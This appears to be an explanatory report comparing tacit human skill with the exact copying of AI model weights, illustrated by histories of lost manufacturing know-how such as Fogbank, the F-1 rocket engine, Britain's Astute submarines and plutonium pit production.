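# Exact copying of tacit skill in AI models and the loss of expertise in human institutions

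## What is tacit skill, and what would it mean to copy it exactly?

Tacit skill, or tacit knowledge, is competence that nobody has fully put into words or formulas, and perhaps nobody can. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, consists of words, drawings, formulas and files, which people can share without meeting. People pass on tacit skill mostly by working side by side, so an institution can lose it when the people who have it leave. A plant may then be unable to make what it once made, even if it still has the drawings and machines. The United States had this problem when it tried to remake Fogbank, a nuclear-warhead material it had produced in the 1980s.

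A trained AI model is a different kind of store because what it can do depends on a file of numbers. A computer can copy that file a thousand times, each copy from the one before, and the last will match the first digit for digit. If the file holds some skill that people cannot write down, that skill can be passed on without loss. How much this matters depends on what tacit skill is and how it gets into the file.

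### Polanyi's idea

The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) pointed out that he could know how to cycle or swim without being able to say how he kept his balance or stayed afloat. He might even be entirely wrong about how he did it and still cycle perfectly well.

The difficulty remains even when somebody finds the explanation. A cyclist who tips to one side stays up by steering into a curve on that side. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives the rule that the radius *r* of the curve should be proportional to the square of the speed *v* divided by the angle of imbalance *α*. With gravitational acceleration *g* included, and for small angles in radians, this is *r* ≈ *v*²/(*gα*). A rider doing 5 metres a second who tips by five degrees needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres, and at twice the speed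 about 117 metres. The formula is correct, but memorising it does not help a beginner learn to ride.

Polanyi explained the gap by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A cyclist attends to the road (focal awareness) while relying on many small muscular adjustments (subsidiary awareness). These adjustments work only while the rider's attention is elsewhere, and a pianist who concentrates on his own fingers can become unable to play. As experimental evidence, Polanyi cited the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon learned from these examples to anticipate the shocks, but when questioned they could not identify the syllables that preceded them.

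Polanyi argued that people can teach cycling, swimming and medical diagnosis without being able to tell pupils everything they know, because pupils discover the rest through their own effort. He granted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill and that this can help in training. But a learner who has mastered those acts separately still has to discover how to combine them.

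Polanyi also made a larger claim, that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. Someone who has memorised a driving manual but never seen a car must still work out which object each word refers to, then practise until they no longer think about the text. The sociologist Harry Collins finds Polanyi's wording needlessly mysterious. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he says more plainly that marks on paper mean nothing until somebody interprets them. The two versions have much the same implication for an institution, because in both the usefulness of even a complete archive depends on how well its future readers can interpret it.

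### Collins's three kinds

Polanyi wrote mainly about the individual mind. Collins was interested in how knowledge moves between people, and he came to think that "tacit" covered three different obstacles to writing knowledge down. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) calls them relational, somatic and collective.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people haven't put into words, though they could do so for any given piece of it if they took the trouble. Someone may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realise what a newcomer needs to hear. Collins found a good deal of it in the 1970s, when he visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser, the TEA laser. No scientist succeeded from written sources alone. One detail that mattered was the electrical inductance of a lead at the top of the device, so the lead had to be short. Early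 builders did not necessarily know this, but they copied existing lasers, short leads included, and the copies worked.

The philosopher Tim Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, doubts that this counts as knowledge. He argues that if nobody was aware that the length mattered, the success came from the copying and not from anything that anyone knew. That is a fair point about the word "knowledge", and it also shows a useful property of copying: it can carry over an important feature before anybody has noticed that the feature matters.

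Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, uses the term "unrecognized knowledge" for cases where an experimenter does something in a certain way, a visitor picks up the habit, and neither realises that anything important has passed between them. His case was the measurement of sapphire's quality factor, which reflects how long a crystal rings after something sets it vibrating and matters for the mirrors in gravitational-wave detectors. A Moscow group had reported quality factors of up to 400 million. For about 20 years no one outside Moscow got above roughly 50 million, though groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried. In 1998 the Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow and a Moscow physicist spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. The physicist returned to Glasgow in the summer of 1999, and after another week's work they measured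 a value above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team then repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present. The skill spread through people who had worked together at the apparatus, though Collins attributes only part of the delay to tacit knowledge, because Western physicists also had reason to wonder whether the Russian crystals were special.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. Examples include balancing on a bicycle and touch-typing, where skilled typists slow down if they think about the keys. Collins attributes the difficulty of performing such tasks by explicit rules to human nerves and muscles. A robot with fast enough reactions might ride a bicycle by following Polanyi's formula, so he holds that somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, meaning that someone could spell out the task for a machine.

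Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person can acquire it only by taking part in it. Examples include the rules of a living language and riding a bicycle in traffic, which depends on what other road users expect. Collins's analysis of a master baker shows that even a craft that looks physical can depend on this knowledge. A machine can do much of the kneading and baking, but the people who make and eat bread judge how much a loaf can vary and still be acceptable. Collins ranks the three kinds of tacit knowledge by how hard they are to make explicit, with relational the easiest and collective the hardest. He does not rule out explaining the collective kind one day, but he says no one can do it by small steps from what is known now.

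The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together, which is why people took so long to distinguish them, but they are lost in different ways. Someone who asks the right question before the last expert retires can save a piece of relational knowledge. Preserving somatic skill takes another person and many hours of practice, or a machine that can perform it. Collective knowledge can vanish when the members of a community stop working together, even if they are all still alive.

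### What weights are and how training sets them

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It takes in numbers that represent something, such as the stones on a Go board. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function. After many layers, the network produces numbers that represent an answer, such as a probability for each possible move. The multipliers are most of what engineers call the network's weights, and a large model has billions of them.

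Nobody chooses their values by hand. Take AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind presented in 2016, whose networks learned from expert games and from games that the program played against itself. Training on expert games begins with weights that are more or less random. The network receives a position from a real game and produces its probabilities, and the training program compares these with the move that the expert played. The comparison gives a single number, the loss *L*, which is large when the prediction was poor. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for every weight *w*, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and the program shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

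*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small step size. After millions of these steps the network predicts expert moves well, although no one has told it any principles of good play. Language models learn in much the same way at first, but they predict the next word of a text instead of an expert's move.

The resulting skill is spread across all the numbers, and nobody can read it off them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that looking inside such systems reveals "vast matrices of billions of numbers", and that developers have no precise idea why a model chooses one word over another. He repeated his colleague Chris Olah's remark that these systems are grown more than they are built. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) observe in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* that the guidance for the search in AlphaGo and its successors is known to have come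 from games, but that no one can state what it consists of.

Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* describes an experiment in which changing very specific features inside a model had a large effect on its behaviour, but calls the research early-stage. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of AI safety similarly concluded in February 2026 that research into how models function is still insufficient. This is a little like Polanyi's motion studies, in that investigators can identify some parts of a skill but are a long way from being able to write it out.

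Copying a model does not require this understanding. Developers save the model's weights at a given moment in a file called a checkpoint. Any computer can duplicate the file and confirm that nothing has changed by comparing short numerical fingerprints of the two versions.

Anybody can copy a model's weights as computer files, even though nobody has formulated what they contain in terms that a person could learn from. This conflicts with a definition of tacit knowledge that seemed safe until recently. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who defined explicit knowledge as what people can formulate in words or symbols and can therefore store and copy by impersonal means, such as computer files. They defined tacit knowledge as what nobody has formulated and people therefore cannot effectively store or transfer in that way.

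Collins would resist calling the contents of a neural net knowledge. He groups neural nets with cats, dogs and paint-spraying machines, as things that carry out mechanical sequences, and says "mechanism" is the better word. Chuma and colleagues use "tacit" more loosely, for information that shapes what a system does without the system being able to state it. One can compare how well skill lasts without settling this question, by checking whether a plant or a model still does what it did ten years ago.

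Exact copying also transfers more than teaching does. Written instructions contain only what the writer knew to be important. A week in the laboratory passes on more, including habits that neither side has noticed, though what is learned depends on who was watching and when. Copying a model's weights transfers everything the model has learned, including its faults and any equivalent of the short lead on the laser, whether or not anyone has identified it.

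### Learning slowly, once

This matters because neural networks learn slowly by human standards. Developers train large language models on trillions of words. A person who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for sixty years would get through fewer than three billion. The comparison somewhat overstates the human advantage, since the training text covers far more subjects than any one person studies, but the gap is still enormous, and people often cite it as evidence that something is badly wrong with the way machines learn.

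Humans, by contrast, have to learn everything again. Each new surgeon, welder and native speaker starts from nothing, and society pays for the teaching in every generation. A network may need to learn a skill only once. This report tests the claim that such exact retention is a large advantage of machine learners and that people have overlooked it. The neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is at least a partial exception, because in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* he calls digital models immortal for this reason. But he presents this advantage together with others, and the claim is hard to judge until they are separated.

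Coverage is how much of a skill the learner captured, and retention is how much of that remains later. Duplication means putting the same skill to work in many places with few extra resources. Sharing means that copies pool what they learn separately. If *N* copies start from the same weights *w*, and copy *i* changes its weights by Δ*wᵢ* while studying its own data, all of them can move to *w* + (1/*N*) ΣΔ*wᵢ*. Hinton's argument that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person depends on duplication and sharing. Perfect retention would not be enough, since even a single stored checkpoint that is never copied or used has that.

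Older ways of storing skill differ in the same ways. A printed manual lasts for centuries and costs little to reproduce, but it covers a craft poorly. A master craftsman knows the whole craft, but keeps it only for a working life and can pass it on only by training apprentices over years.

Coverage and retention are the easiest to confuse. Suppose a learner captures a fraction *c* of a skill (coverage), and a fraction *ρ* survives each handover to a successor (retention). After *n* handovers, *cρⁿ* is left. A workshop that starts with the whole skill and keeps 95 per cent at each handover has about 60 per cent after ten. A model that captures only 60 per cent but loses nothing is behind the workshop until then and ahead of it afterwards. Real skills don't follow this formula exactly, because apprentices rediscover things and improve on their masters, and a process can fail completely if one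 small step is missing. But the calculation shows why the question is mainly about retention. If *ρ* in well-run institutions is very close to one, exact copying adds little to what people already manage. If it is much lower, even a mediocre learner that never forgets will overtake them.

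## What went wrong with Fogbank, and would exact copies of its makers have prevented it?

Fogbank is the code name of a material in the W76, a warhead on the US Navy's submarine-launched Trident II missiles. Its composition and function are secret, but how the American weapons complex lost and regained the ability to make it is largely public. The main source is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

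### From closure to recovery

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank in the 1980s. In the early 1990s, when nobody yet planned to refurbish the W76, the government decided to stop making Fogbank and dismantle the facilities. Only a pilot plant that had made small quantities for tests survived. The United States also ended underground nuclear testing in 1992, and with it the development of new, untested designs. After that, it kept its existing warheads and replaced their ageing parts. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that runs the weapons complex, began a programme to extend the W76's service life by 20 to 30 years, for which it needed Fogbank again.

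At the start of the programme, NNSA listed Fogbank among the highest risks because the material was hard to make, few records of the process existed, and almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left. NNSA planned to build a new plant early enough to relearn the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop an alternative material in case all else failed, but it carried out none of this as intended.

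NNSA judged that two years would be enough to test and perfect the process. It set March 2005 as the opening date for the new plant and planned backwards from that date, with no allowance for delay. The plant was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and calibrate the instruments. The contractor and NNSA also disagreed about which safety rules applied. Late in the project, NNSA imposed stricter ones, which meant adding equipment that could withstand storms and earthquakes. The manager of the W76 programme had no authority over the construction and took the problem to headquarters, which did not resolve it. The plant opened about a year late, which halved the time planned for relearning the process.

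Work at the pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, then stopped because NNSA had moved the money to other warheads. NNSA found new funds in 2004, and the staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality. But they did less of this work than planned.

NNSA dropped the alternative material almost at once. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs the nuclear components of the W76, could not yet show conclusively with computer models that a substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank. The Navy preferred the original, which had a record in real nuclear tests. NNSA was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before, although its own review of the earlier W87 warhead refurbishment had warned against this kind of reasoning.

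In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with the final batches from the new plant. That same month NNSA's head, Thomas D'Agostino, told a House subcommittee that "we are not out of the woods yet", in testimony reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *FOGBANK* (2008). NNSA then launched "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for the design laboratories and the production plants. It was trying to complete the first refurbished warhead by the planned date of September 2007, but failed. NNSA returned to the alternative material. It began producing good Fogbank in the spring of 2008, and the first refurbished W76 followed that September.

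According to GAO, the Fogbank problems caused a one-year delay and cost $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million solving the production problems, $23 million on the alternative material, and $24 million keeping Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, on stand-by while it had nothing to assemble. Some retellings count the $23 million twice and give a total of $92 million. Part of the $24 million maintained the skills of Pantex's technicians, so NNSA was paying one workforce to stay in practice while another tried to recover a skill that had lapsed. The Navy had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads and wait another year, until April 2009, for the planned start of the warhead exchange on its submarines.

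### Lost knowledge or a lost factory?

People soon argued over the cause, partly because the answer mattered for policy. In 2007 D'Agostino wanted a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which would have removed the need to make Fogbank. *Curating the Stockpile*, a commentary by the disarmament group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, recalls that advocates of such warheads used the loss of Fogbank to argue that refurbishing old ones could not work for long. Opponents of new warheads had reason to prefer a cause that better administration could fix. Once NNSA was making Fogbank again, it had reason to play down the idea that it had forgotten anything.

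GAO wrote that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". The evidence is that records were scarce, the staff had left, and NNSA's own plan set aside two years for relearning. At the pilot plant, certain techniques turned out to matter a great deal for quality. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s may well have used those techniques, but the new staff had to find them by trial. Anyone would expect this kind of loss when a skilled crew retires.

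NNSA rejected this account in an August 2009 list of questions and answers, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington think tank, reprinted as *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The agency denied that it had lost the recipe or forgotten how to produce the material. It said the government had dismantled a factory and had to build a new one from scratch, with the troubles that come with any complex new production line. NNSA conceded only that the retirement of experienced staff "further complicated" the task.

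NNSA's denial has some merit. A new team reconstructed the process from historical records, so some kind of recipe had survived, and even people who remembered the process could not have made Fogbank without a plant. But the denial is hard to reconcile with NNSA's behaviour. If the agency had still known how to make the material, it would not have needed a year or two of test runs to relearn the process. In December 2008, eight months before the denial, NNSA had also told the auditors that it generally agreed with the classified version of their report.

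NNSA and GAO were partly using "recipe" in different senses. NNSA had a written procedure, which is explicit knowledge. GAO was asking whether anyone could use that procedure to produce good material, and nobody could until 2008.

### How much was bad management?

The auditors cited lost knowledge, but their main criticism was that NNSA had identified the risk in 2000, devised a sensible plan and then failed to carry it out. They noted that the new plant opened a year late and that this delay matched the warhead's "almost exactly". In *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read the audit as showing that poor planning and managerial incompetence mattered at least as much as the lack of a trained workforce or modern facilities.

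The dates support the auditors better than the two equal delays do, since those could be a coincidence. The plant opened in about March 2006 and NNSA was making good Fogbank by the spring of 2008, so relearning took roughly the two years that the planners had allowed. If the plant had opened in March 2005 and the work had gone at the same pace, NNSA would have had good material by the spring of 2007, in time for the September date. The extra effort of Code Blue may have sped up the work, in which case an earlier start would have helped by somewhat less than a full year.

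NNSA's other refurbishments also suggest that it might well have been late with Fogbank even if all the original makers had still been at work. The earlier refurbishment of the W87 ran about two years late and more than $300 million over budget. In the refurbishment of the B61 bomb, which overlapped with that of the W76, NNSA again set a schedule that left no time for unexpected problems. It spent $11 million trying to develop a new plastic part and could not make one that met all the requirements. It managed without the new part only because the military relaxed a requirement and other B61 bombs, then being taken apart, yielded enough of the old plastic.

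Bad management explains most of the gap between the plan and the outcome. Forgetting explains why the plan included two years of relearning, or at least part of that time, because any new plant needs a while to run smoothly. The often-quoted $69 million is therefore a poor measure of what forgetting cost, since it covers only the overrun on a plan that already included relearning. No published figure gives the cost of the lost skill alone.

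GAO has continued to treat the episode as a warning. *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, an article from the defence news site TWZ, quotes Allison Bawden, a GAO director, telling Congress in March 2020 that future weapons would require explosives that NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993. She cited Fogbank as an example of what can happen when production restarts.

### What the original makers did not know

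"Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", a 2009 article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, explained what was wrong with the batches of March 2007. The new team had followed the historical process as closely as it could, in a plant that met modern health and safety requirements. According to TWZ, which drew on the article, the problem was that the new Fogbank was purer than the old.

Modern cleaning of one of the inputs was more thorough than in the 1980s and removed a substance that the older method had left behind. During production, that substance had formed an impurity that subtly changed the material's structure in a way that a later stage of the process relied on. Without the impurity, the final product was not good enough. The original makers had recorded similar failures but never identified the cause. Nobody had written down that the impurity was necessary or checked that there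 was enough of it.

Once the investigators understood this, the fix was simple. The team worked out how much of the impurity the material needed, added what was missing in a separate step, and began to monitor the result.

Nobody had ever known the decisive fact, so this loss differs from the one the auditors described, in which an expert retires without passing on a technique. It resembles the case of the short lead that early builders of Collins's laser unknowingly copied. Thornton's objection to calling that knowledge applies even more strongly here, because the laser builders at least made the short lead themselves, while the Fogbank makers may have done nothing to secure the impurity except use the input as it came to them.

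The old plant's competence therefore depended on a slightly impure raw material as well as on the workers and the written procedure, though nobody realized it. As long as a raw material stays the same, nobody can tell how much it contributes, so the workers and the procedure get the credit, and the mistake shows only when something changes. A manufacturer that changes an input, even for a good reason such as safety or better quality, can lose an ability that it did not know depended on that input.

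Damascus steel blades are another case. Smiths forged these blades, known for their wavy surface patterns, from ingots of Indian steel called wootz, and the art of making them later died out. *The Key Role of Impurities in Ancient Damascus Steel Blades* traces the pattern to small amounts of certain elements in the ingots. These elements help hard particles of iron carbide line up in bands. Probably only some regions of India had ore with the right impurities, so a smith who had inherited every movement of the old masters would still have failed with steel from elsewhere. He would have had no way to tell whether his technique or the metal was at fault. A. H. Pendray, who co-wrote the paper, and his colleagues have since made blades that match the best museum pieces both on the surface and under the microscope.

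Better records might have helped with Fogbank. Nobody could have written down the reason for the impurity, but if the plant had routinely recorded where its inputs came from, how they were cleaned and what they contained, a later team could have compared its own inputs with them. Routine records like these are useful because the people keeping them don't need to know which entries will matter.

*The knowledge issue* (2026) of Los Alamos's magazine describes a happier example. Workers at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, now closed, documented in detail how they made plutonium cores for warheads, and the laboratory still uses those documents to inform its decisions. Finding the relevant page can be difficult, however. The manager of a new AI search tool at Los Alamos says a person would have needed something like 2,000 years to catalogue and index the laboratory's eight decades of weapons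 documents. The tool now covers more than two million of them, but it can find an old note about the cleanliness of an input only if somebody wrote one.

### If the makers had been stored exactly

Suppose Y-12 had stored exact copies of its Fogbank crew in 1989, with all their skills and habits, and later put them to work in the new plant. An AI developer does roughly this when it saves a model checkpoint and runs it again years later. The copies would have forgotten nothing, but everything else would have been as it actually was.

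| Source of trouble | With an exact copy of the crew |
|---|---|
| The old plant no longer existed | Remains |
| The new plant opened a year late | Remains |
| Staff had to reconstruct and practise the process | Mostly gone, though the crew would need time to adapt to new equipment |
| Staff did not know which techniques affected quality | Mostly gone |
| A cleaner input no longer produced the necessary impurity | Remains, unless the crew did the cleaning in its old way |
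| NNSA paid for an alternative material and an idle assembly plant | Gone only if good Fogbank arrived in time |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* puts the cost of the new plant at $50 million, more than twice what NNSA spent on solving the production problems. A stored crew would not have saved any of that money, settled the dispute over safety rules or given the programme manager more authority, because the people who made Fogbank in the 1980s were not the people who built factories or drew up budgets in the 2000s.

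The impurity is the hardest item to judge because much depends on who cleaned the input. If the crew cleaned it themselves, and the new rules allowed the old method, exact copies would have left the impurity in as before and made good Fogbank without knowing why, because they would have kept the workers' habits as well as their knowledge. But if somebody else had already cleaned the input, or if modern rules required a better method, even exact copies would have produced the same bad batches.

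Even then, the copies would have had some advantages. They would have been ready to make full batches soon after the plant opened in 2006, so they would have met the problem months earlier than the real team did. They had seen similar failures before. Most importantly, they would have known that they were working as they always had. When a new team produces a bad batch, it has to consider its technique, its reading of the old records, the equipment and the materials. An experienced crew that suddenly fails in a new plant will suspect much sooner that something around it has changed. But years of success might instead have made the crew slow to believe that its understanding of the process was incomplete.

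The real team discovered the problem in March 2007 and was making good Fogbank about a year later. As a rough estimate, a copied crew that met the same problem in mid-2006 and also needed a year would have solved it by mid-2007. The first warhead could then have been ready on time or only a little late, despite the late plant. If the crew's old cleaning habits had survived, the problem would not have occurred, and NNSA would have saved nearly all of the $69 million.

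Exact copies of the makers would probably have prevented most of the delay, although they could not have told anyone what was wrong. An ordinary team with a plant that opened on time would probably have prevented most of it too. NNSA could have met its date either by keeping the skill or by leaving enough time to relearn it, and it did neither. The argument of 2009 was so hard to settle partly because each side could truthfully say that avoiding the failure it pointed to would have prevented most of the delay.

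To be sure of a smooth restart, Y-12 would have had to preserve the crew, the old equipment, and a supply of the old input, or at least a sample of it for comparison. A sealed jar of the input from 1989 might have been more useful than the whole crew for understanding the impurity. The same caution applies to an AI model, whose skill also depends on things outside its weights, such as the software that runs it.

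### What relearning added

The process NNSA recovered is better than the one it lost in that people understand it better. The original makers depended on an impurity that happened to be in their raw material. Their successors know that they need it and how much, and they check that it is there. If a supplier changes its cleaning method again, they can correct for it. In its August 2009 answers, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted, NNSA maintained that the new Fogbank is "as good as, if not better than, the original product".

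Recovering Fogbank was harder than Nuclear Watch New Mexico suggested when it concluded that NNSA only had to give the problem some emphasis. Code Blue provided that emphasis, but NNSA still missed the deadline. An investigation into why a faithful reconstruction had failed solved the problem, and it had advantages that many others would lack: the customer was willing to pay and wait, the old records gave the team a place to start, and tests could distinguish good material from bad. If the new Fogbank had been faulty in a way that no available test could detect, NNSA might have put it into warheads without discovering the fault.

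Exact copies of the old makers would have preserved their ignorance along with their skill. With the same people, equipment and slightly impure input, Y-12 could have made good Fogbank for decades without discovering that the impurity mattered. This counts against exact copying only if the copies do nothing but repeat the old routine. An organisation that could run many copies of the same crew could also give one crew the old input and an identical crew the new one. Any difference in the product would then have to come from the input, so the organisation could have found the cause without first losing the skill.

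## Which other manufacturing skills have been lost, and what did it take to recover them?

Rich countries have struggled to make rocket engines, submarines and the plutonium cores of warheads again after long gaps in production, as happened with Fogbank. For each, one can ask what survived the gap, what was missing, how people found out, and what recovery took.

### The F-1 rocket engine

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. NASA launched 65 of them between 1967 and 1973, according to Space.com's *Blast from the Past* (2013). According to a popular story, NASA then lost or destroyed the blueprints and so could not build the rocket again.

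The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle*, whose author had visited several federal archives, calls the story partly true. Hundreds of thousands of pages survive near Atlanta, with considerable gaps. No complete set ever existed, because the contractors who built the stages kept their own paperwork and could throw it away when their contracts ended. They also scrapped the tooling, some of it large enough to hold fuel tanks ten metres across.

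The engine fared better than the rest of the rocket. Its maker, Rocketdyne, filled twenty volumes with details of how to produce it. It also tape-recorded interviews with the people who had designed and built the engine, asking which parts were difficult and what tricks they had learned. Rocketdyne was collecting what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. About fifteen engines also survived, in storage or on display.

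The records omitted much of the handwork. Engineers in the 1960s designed and made parts, then repeatedly tested and changed them under tight deadlines, and they did not document everything they learned. Workers built the engines by hand, and each engine had quirks that nobody wrote down.

This became a practical problem when NASA was planning a new rocket on the scale of the Saturn V. An Ars Technica article, excerpted by the blogger Bayou Renaissance Man (2013) in *Resurrecting part of Saturn V*, reported that nobody at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had real experience with such large engines burning kerosene and liquid oxygen. So, according to NASA, a team of engineers, most of them born after the last Saturn V flew, took apart two old F-1s and restored some of the parts. They made computer models of the hardware, which let them study the engine as workers had actually built it.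 On 10 January 2013 they fired a gas generator, the small burner that drives the engine's pumps, for 20 seconds.

Measuring an old engine is a good way to recover undocumented changes, but an engineer can measure the size and position of a weld without learning how the welder held the torch or how many attempts he threw away. The 2013 team also aimed only to understand the engine and design an updated successor, and making one working component takes much less than setting up a production line.

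The only figure for full recovery is a 1992 estimate by Rocketdyne, which put the cost of reopening the F-1 production line at $315 million, or about 18 per cent of the $1.77 billion that the original eight-year development had cost in similar dollars. The estimate apparently left out the special test stands. Nearly twenty years after the last launch, the company still had 248 employees with F-1 experience, and another 76 had retired but were available. According to The Space Review, many of them had gone by the mid-2000s, so the cost would have risen.

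NASA never placed the order, so nobody knows whether the estimate was accurate. Nobody has needed the skills for building the F-1 badly enough to recover them. NASA would not want an exact copy today, because manufacturers now have computer-controlled machines, lighter alloys and welding methods that did not exist in the 1960s.

### Britain's Astute submarines

In March 1997 Britain's Ministry of Defence signed a contract for the first three boats of the Astute class, nuclear-powered attack submarines to be built at Barrow-in-Furness in north-west England. Almost twenty years had passed since the design of the previous class, the Vanguard. The main account of what followed is *Learning from Experience* (2011), a study by the American research organisation RAND for the ministry.

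Much more survived here than with Fogbank or the F-1. The Barrow yard had built most of Britain's nuclear submarines and was still open. Some of its designers and craftsmen had stayed on to build surface ships, but these were much simpler and gave them little practice at submarine work. The Navy had submarines at sea, and a dockyard in Plymouth repaired them.

But employment at Barrow had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Many suppliers had left the business, and most of the older parts that planners hoped to reuse were no longer available. The ministry had lost expertise too. It had 50 people at the yard during the Vanguard programme and now had four.

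Barrow's craftsmen were used to drawings with little detail, and relied on years of experience to decide how to build what they saw. The new design software produced very detailed drawings, which even set out the steps to follow. At first, the added detail unexpectedly caused confusion and delay rather than making up for lost experience. The workers had to learn to follow the drawings, and the designers had to adapt them to what the workers needed.

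It took managers five years, until August 2002, to discover that the programme was more than three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget. The programme had no master plan to measure progress against. The contract paid the yard partly by how much pipe and cable it installed, so the yard installed them before the design was finished and later had to rip them out.

VSEL, the experienced company that owned the yard, had expected trouble. Its bid for the contract allowed for higher costs because its suppliers had not made submarine equipment for years. One person RAND interviewed remembered its proposal as "an expensive and dull design". The ministry preferred a cheaper bid from GEC Marconi, which had little or no experience with British submarines. GEC Marconi bought the yard during the competition but kept the two bidding teams apart. When the yard's staff finally saw the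 winning bid, they realised the winners had not understood how hard the job would be. Judging how hard a job will be is also a skill that comes from practice, and the ministry was losing the people who could have told which bidder had it.

Recovery began in 2003 with help from General Dynamics Electric Boat, an American company that was still building submarines. About 100 of its designers and managers worked on the Astute, a dozen or so at Barrow and the rest in the United States over a secure data link. They helped set up the software, produced detailed drawings and taught the yard new ways of assembling a submarine in sections. One of them eventually became the project's director. This was much like the visits between Moscow and Glasgow that spread the skill of measuring sapphire, except that most of the Electric Boat staff worked remotely. At least some of the skill could be passed on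 that way, provided that people at both ends were working on the same job.

After the first boat, HMS *Astute*, was launched in 2007, an oil pump failed and damaged the bearings of two turbine generators. RAND attributes the mishaps of this period to lost knowledge and the lack of a proper test programme. The Barrow shipyard had last tested the first boat of a new class about 17 years earlier. By 2009, according to Britain's National Audit Office, the contract was £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent, over its original price, and the first boat was 57 months late. It joined the Navy in August 2010.

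Lost skills account for only part of the overrun, and even a fully skilled workforce would have struggled to meet the contract. The design office was near London, hundreds of kilometres from the yard, which had three owners in less than five years. Planners expected four of the thirteen main systems to be new, but ten were new or heavily modified. The negotiators had also cut the allowance for unforeseen problems from £451 million to £133 million.

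RAND does not conclude that Britain should have avoided the gap. Building submarines that nobody needs to keep a yard busy is also expensive, and letting a skill lapse and paying to rebuild it may be cheaper. The mistake was failing to budget for the rebuilding. NNSA had at least set aside two years for relearning how to make Fogbank.

### Plutonium cores after Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the plutonium cores, or pits, that are still in American warheads. Production ended in 1989 after the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant. Hundreds of boxes of its reports, laboratory notebooks, technical illustrations and welding procedures went to a vault in Denver, where they were "nearly forgotten", according to *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020).

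This is a very good archive, partly because notebooks can include failed attempts. But no archive can supply a building where people can safely handle plutonium, the equipment for it, or workers who have practised there. The engineers who fired the F-1's gas generator could start with hardware from a museum, whereas nobody can reopen Rocky Flats that way.

This gap was known from the start because the country had closed its only large pit plant. The difficulty of closing it shows in missed or uncertain production targets. The law required Los Alamos to make at least 10 pits for the stockpile in fiscal year 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether the laboratory had met the requirement, NNSA declined to say, citing classification. *DOE/NNSA War Reserve (WR) pit production commitments and results at LANL* (2025), a table by the Los Alamos Study Group,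 a watchdog group, lists no stockpile pits for 2022 or 2023.

In April 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House subcommittee that Los Alamos had "just begun" plutonium pit production, as Salem (2026) reported in *EnergySec*. Officials were confident that it could make 100 pits by 2028, according to Arms Control Today's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (2026). A deputy director of the laboratory, quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor*, said it was ahead of its own schedule to reach 30 a year by 2028. The law set a deadline of 2026 for that rate.

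A second plant, at Savannah River in South Carolina, is much further from completion. In February 2026, GAO expected NNSA to finish it by September 2035 at a cost of more than $22 billion, according to Arms Control Today's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*. Someone who started work at Rocky Flats at 18 in its last year will be about 64 by then.

It is impossible to tell from the public record how much of this delay comes from lost skill. GAO blamed the delays in equipping Los Alamos on the priority given to the first pit for a new warhead and on trouble buying gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle radioactive material. Neither cause involves a forgotten technique. In a January 2023 audit, GAO said the return to pit production was probably NNSA's largest investment ever in weapons production facilities, and found that the agency had no comprehensive schedule or cost estimate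 for it. Most of the visible expense is for buildings and equipment, as it was with Fogbank.

The gap arose partly because pits age slowly, so the United States could go for decades without a large plant. RAND describes the same effect with submarines, which now stay in service longer and need replacing less often. When a product lasts longer, its makers get less practice and are more likely to have retired before anyone wants another.

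### Could people forget a whole technology?

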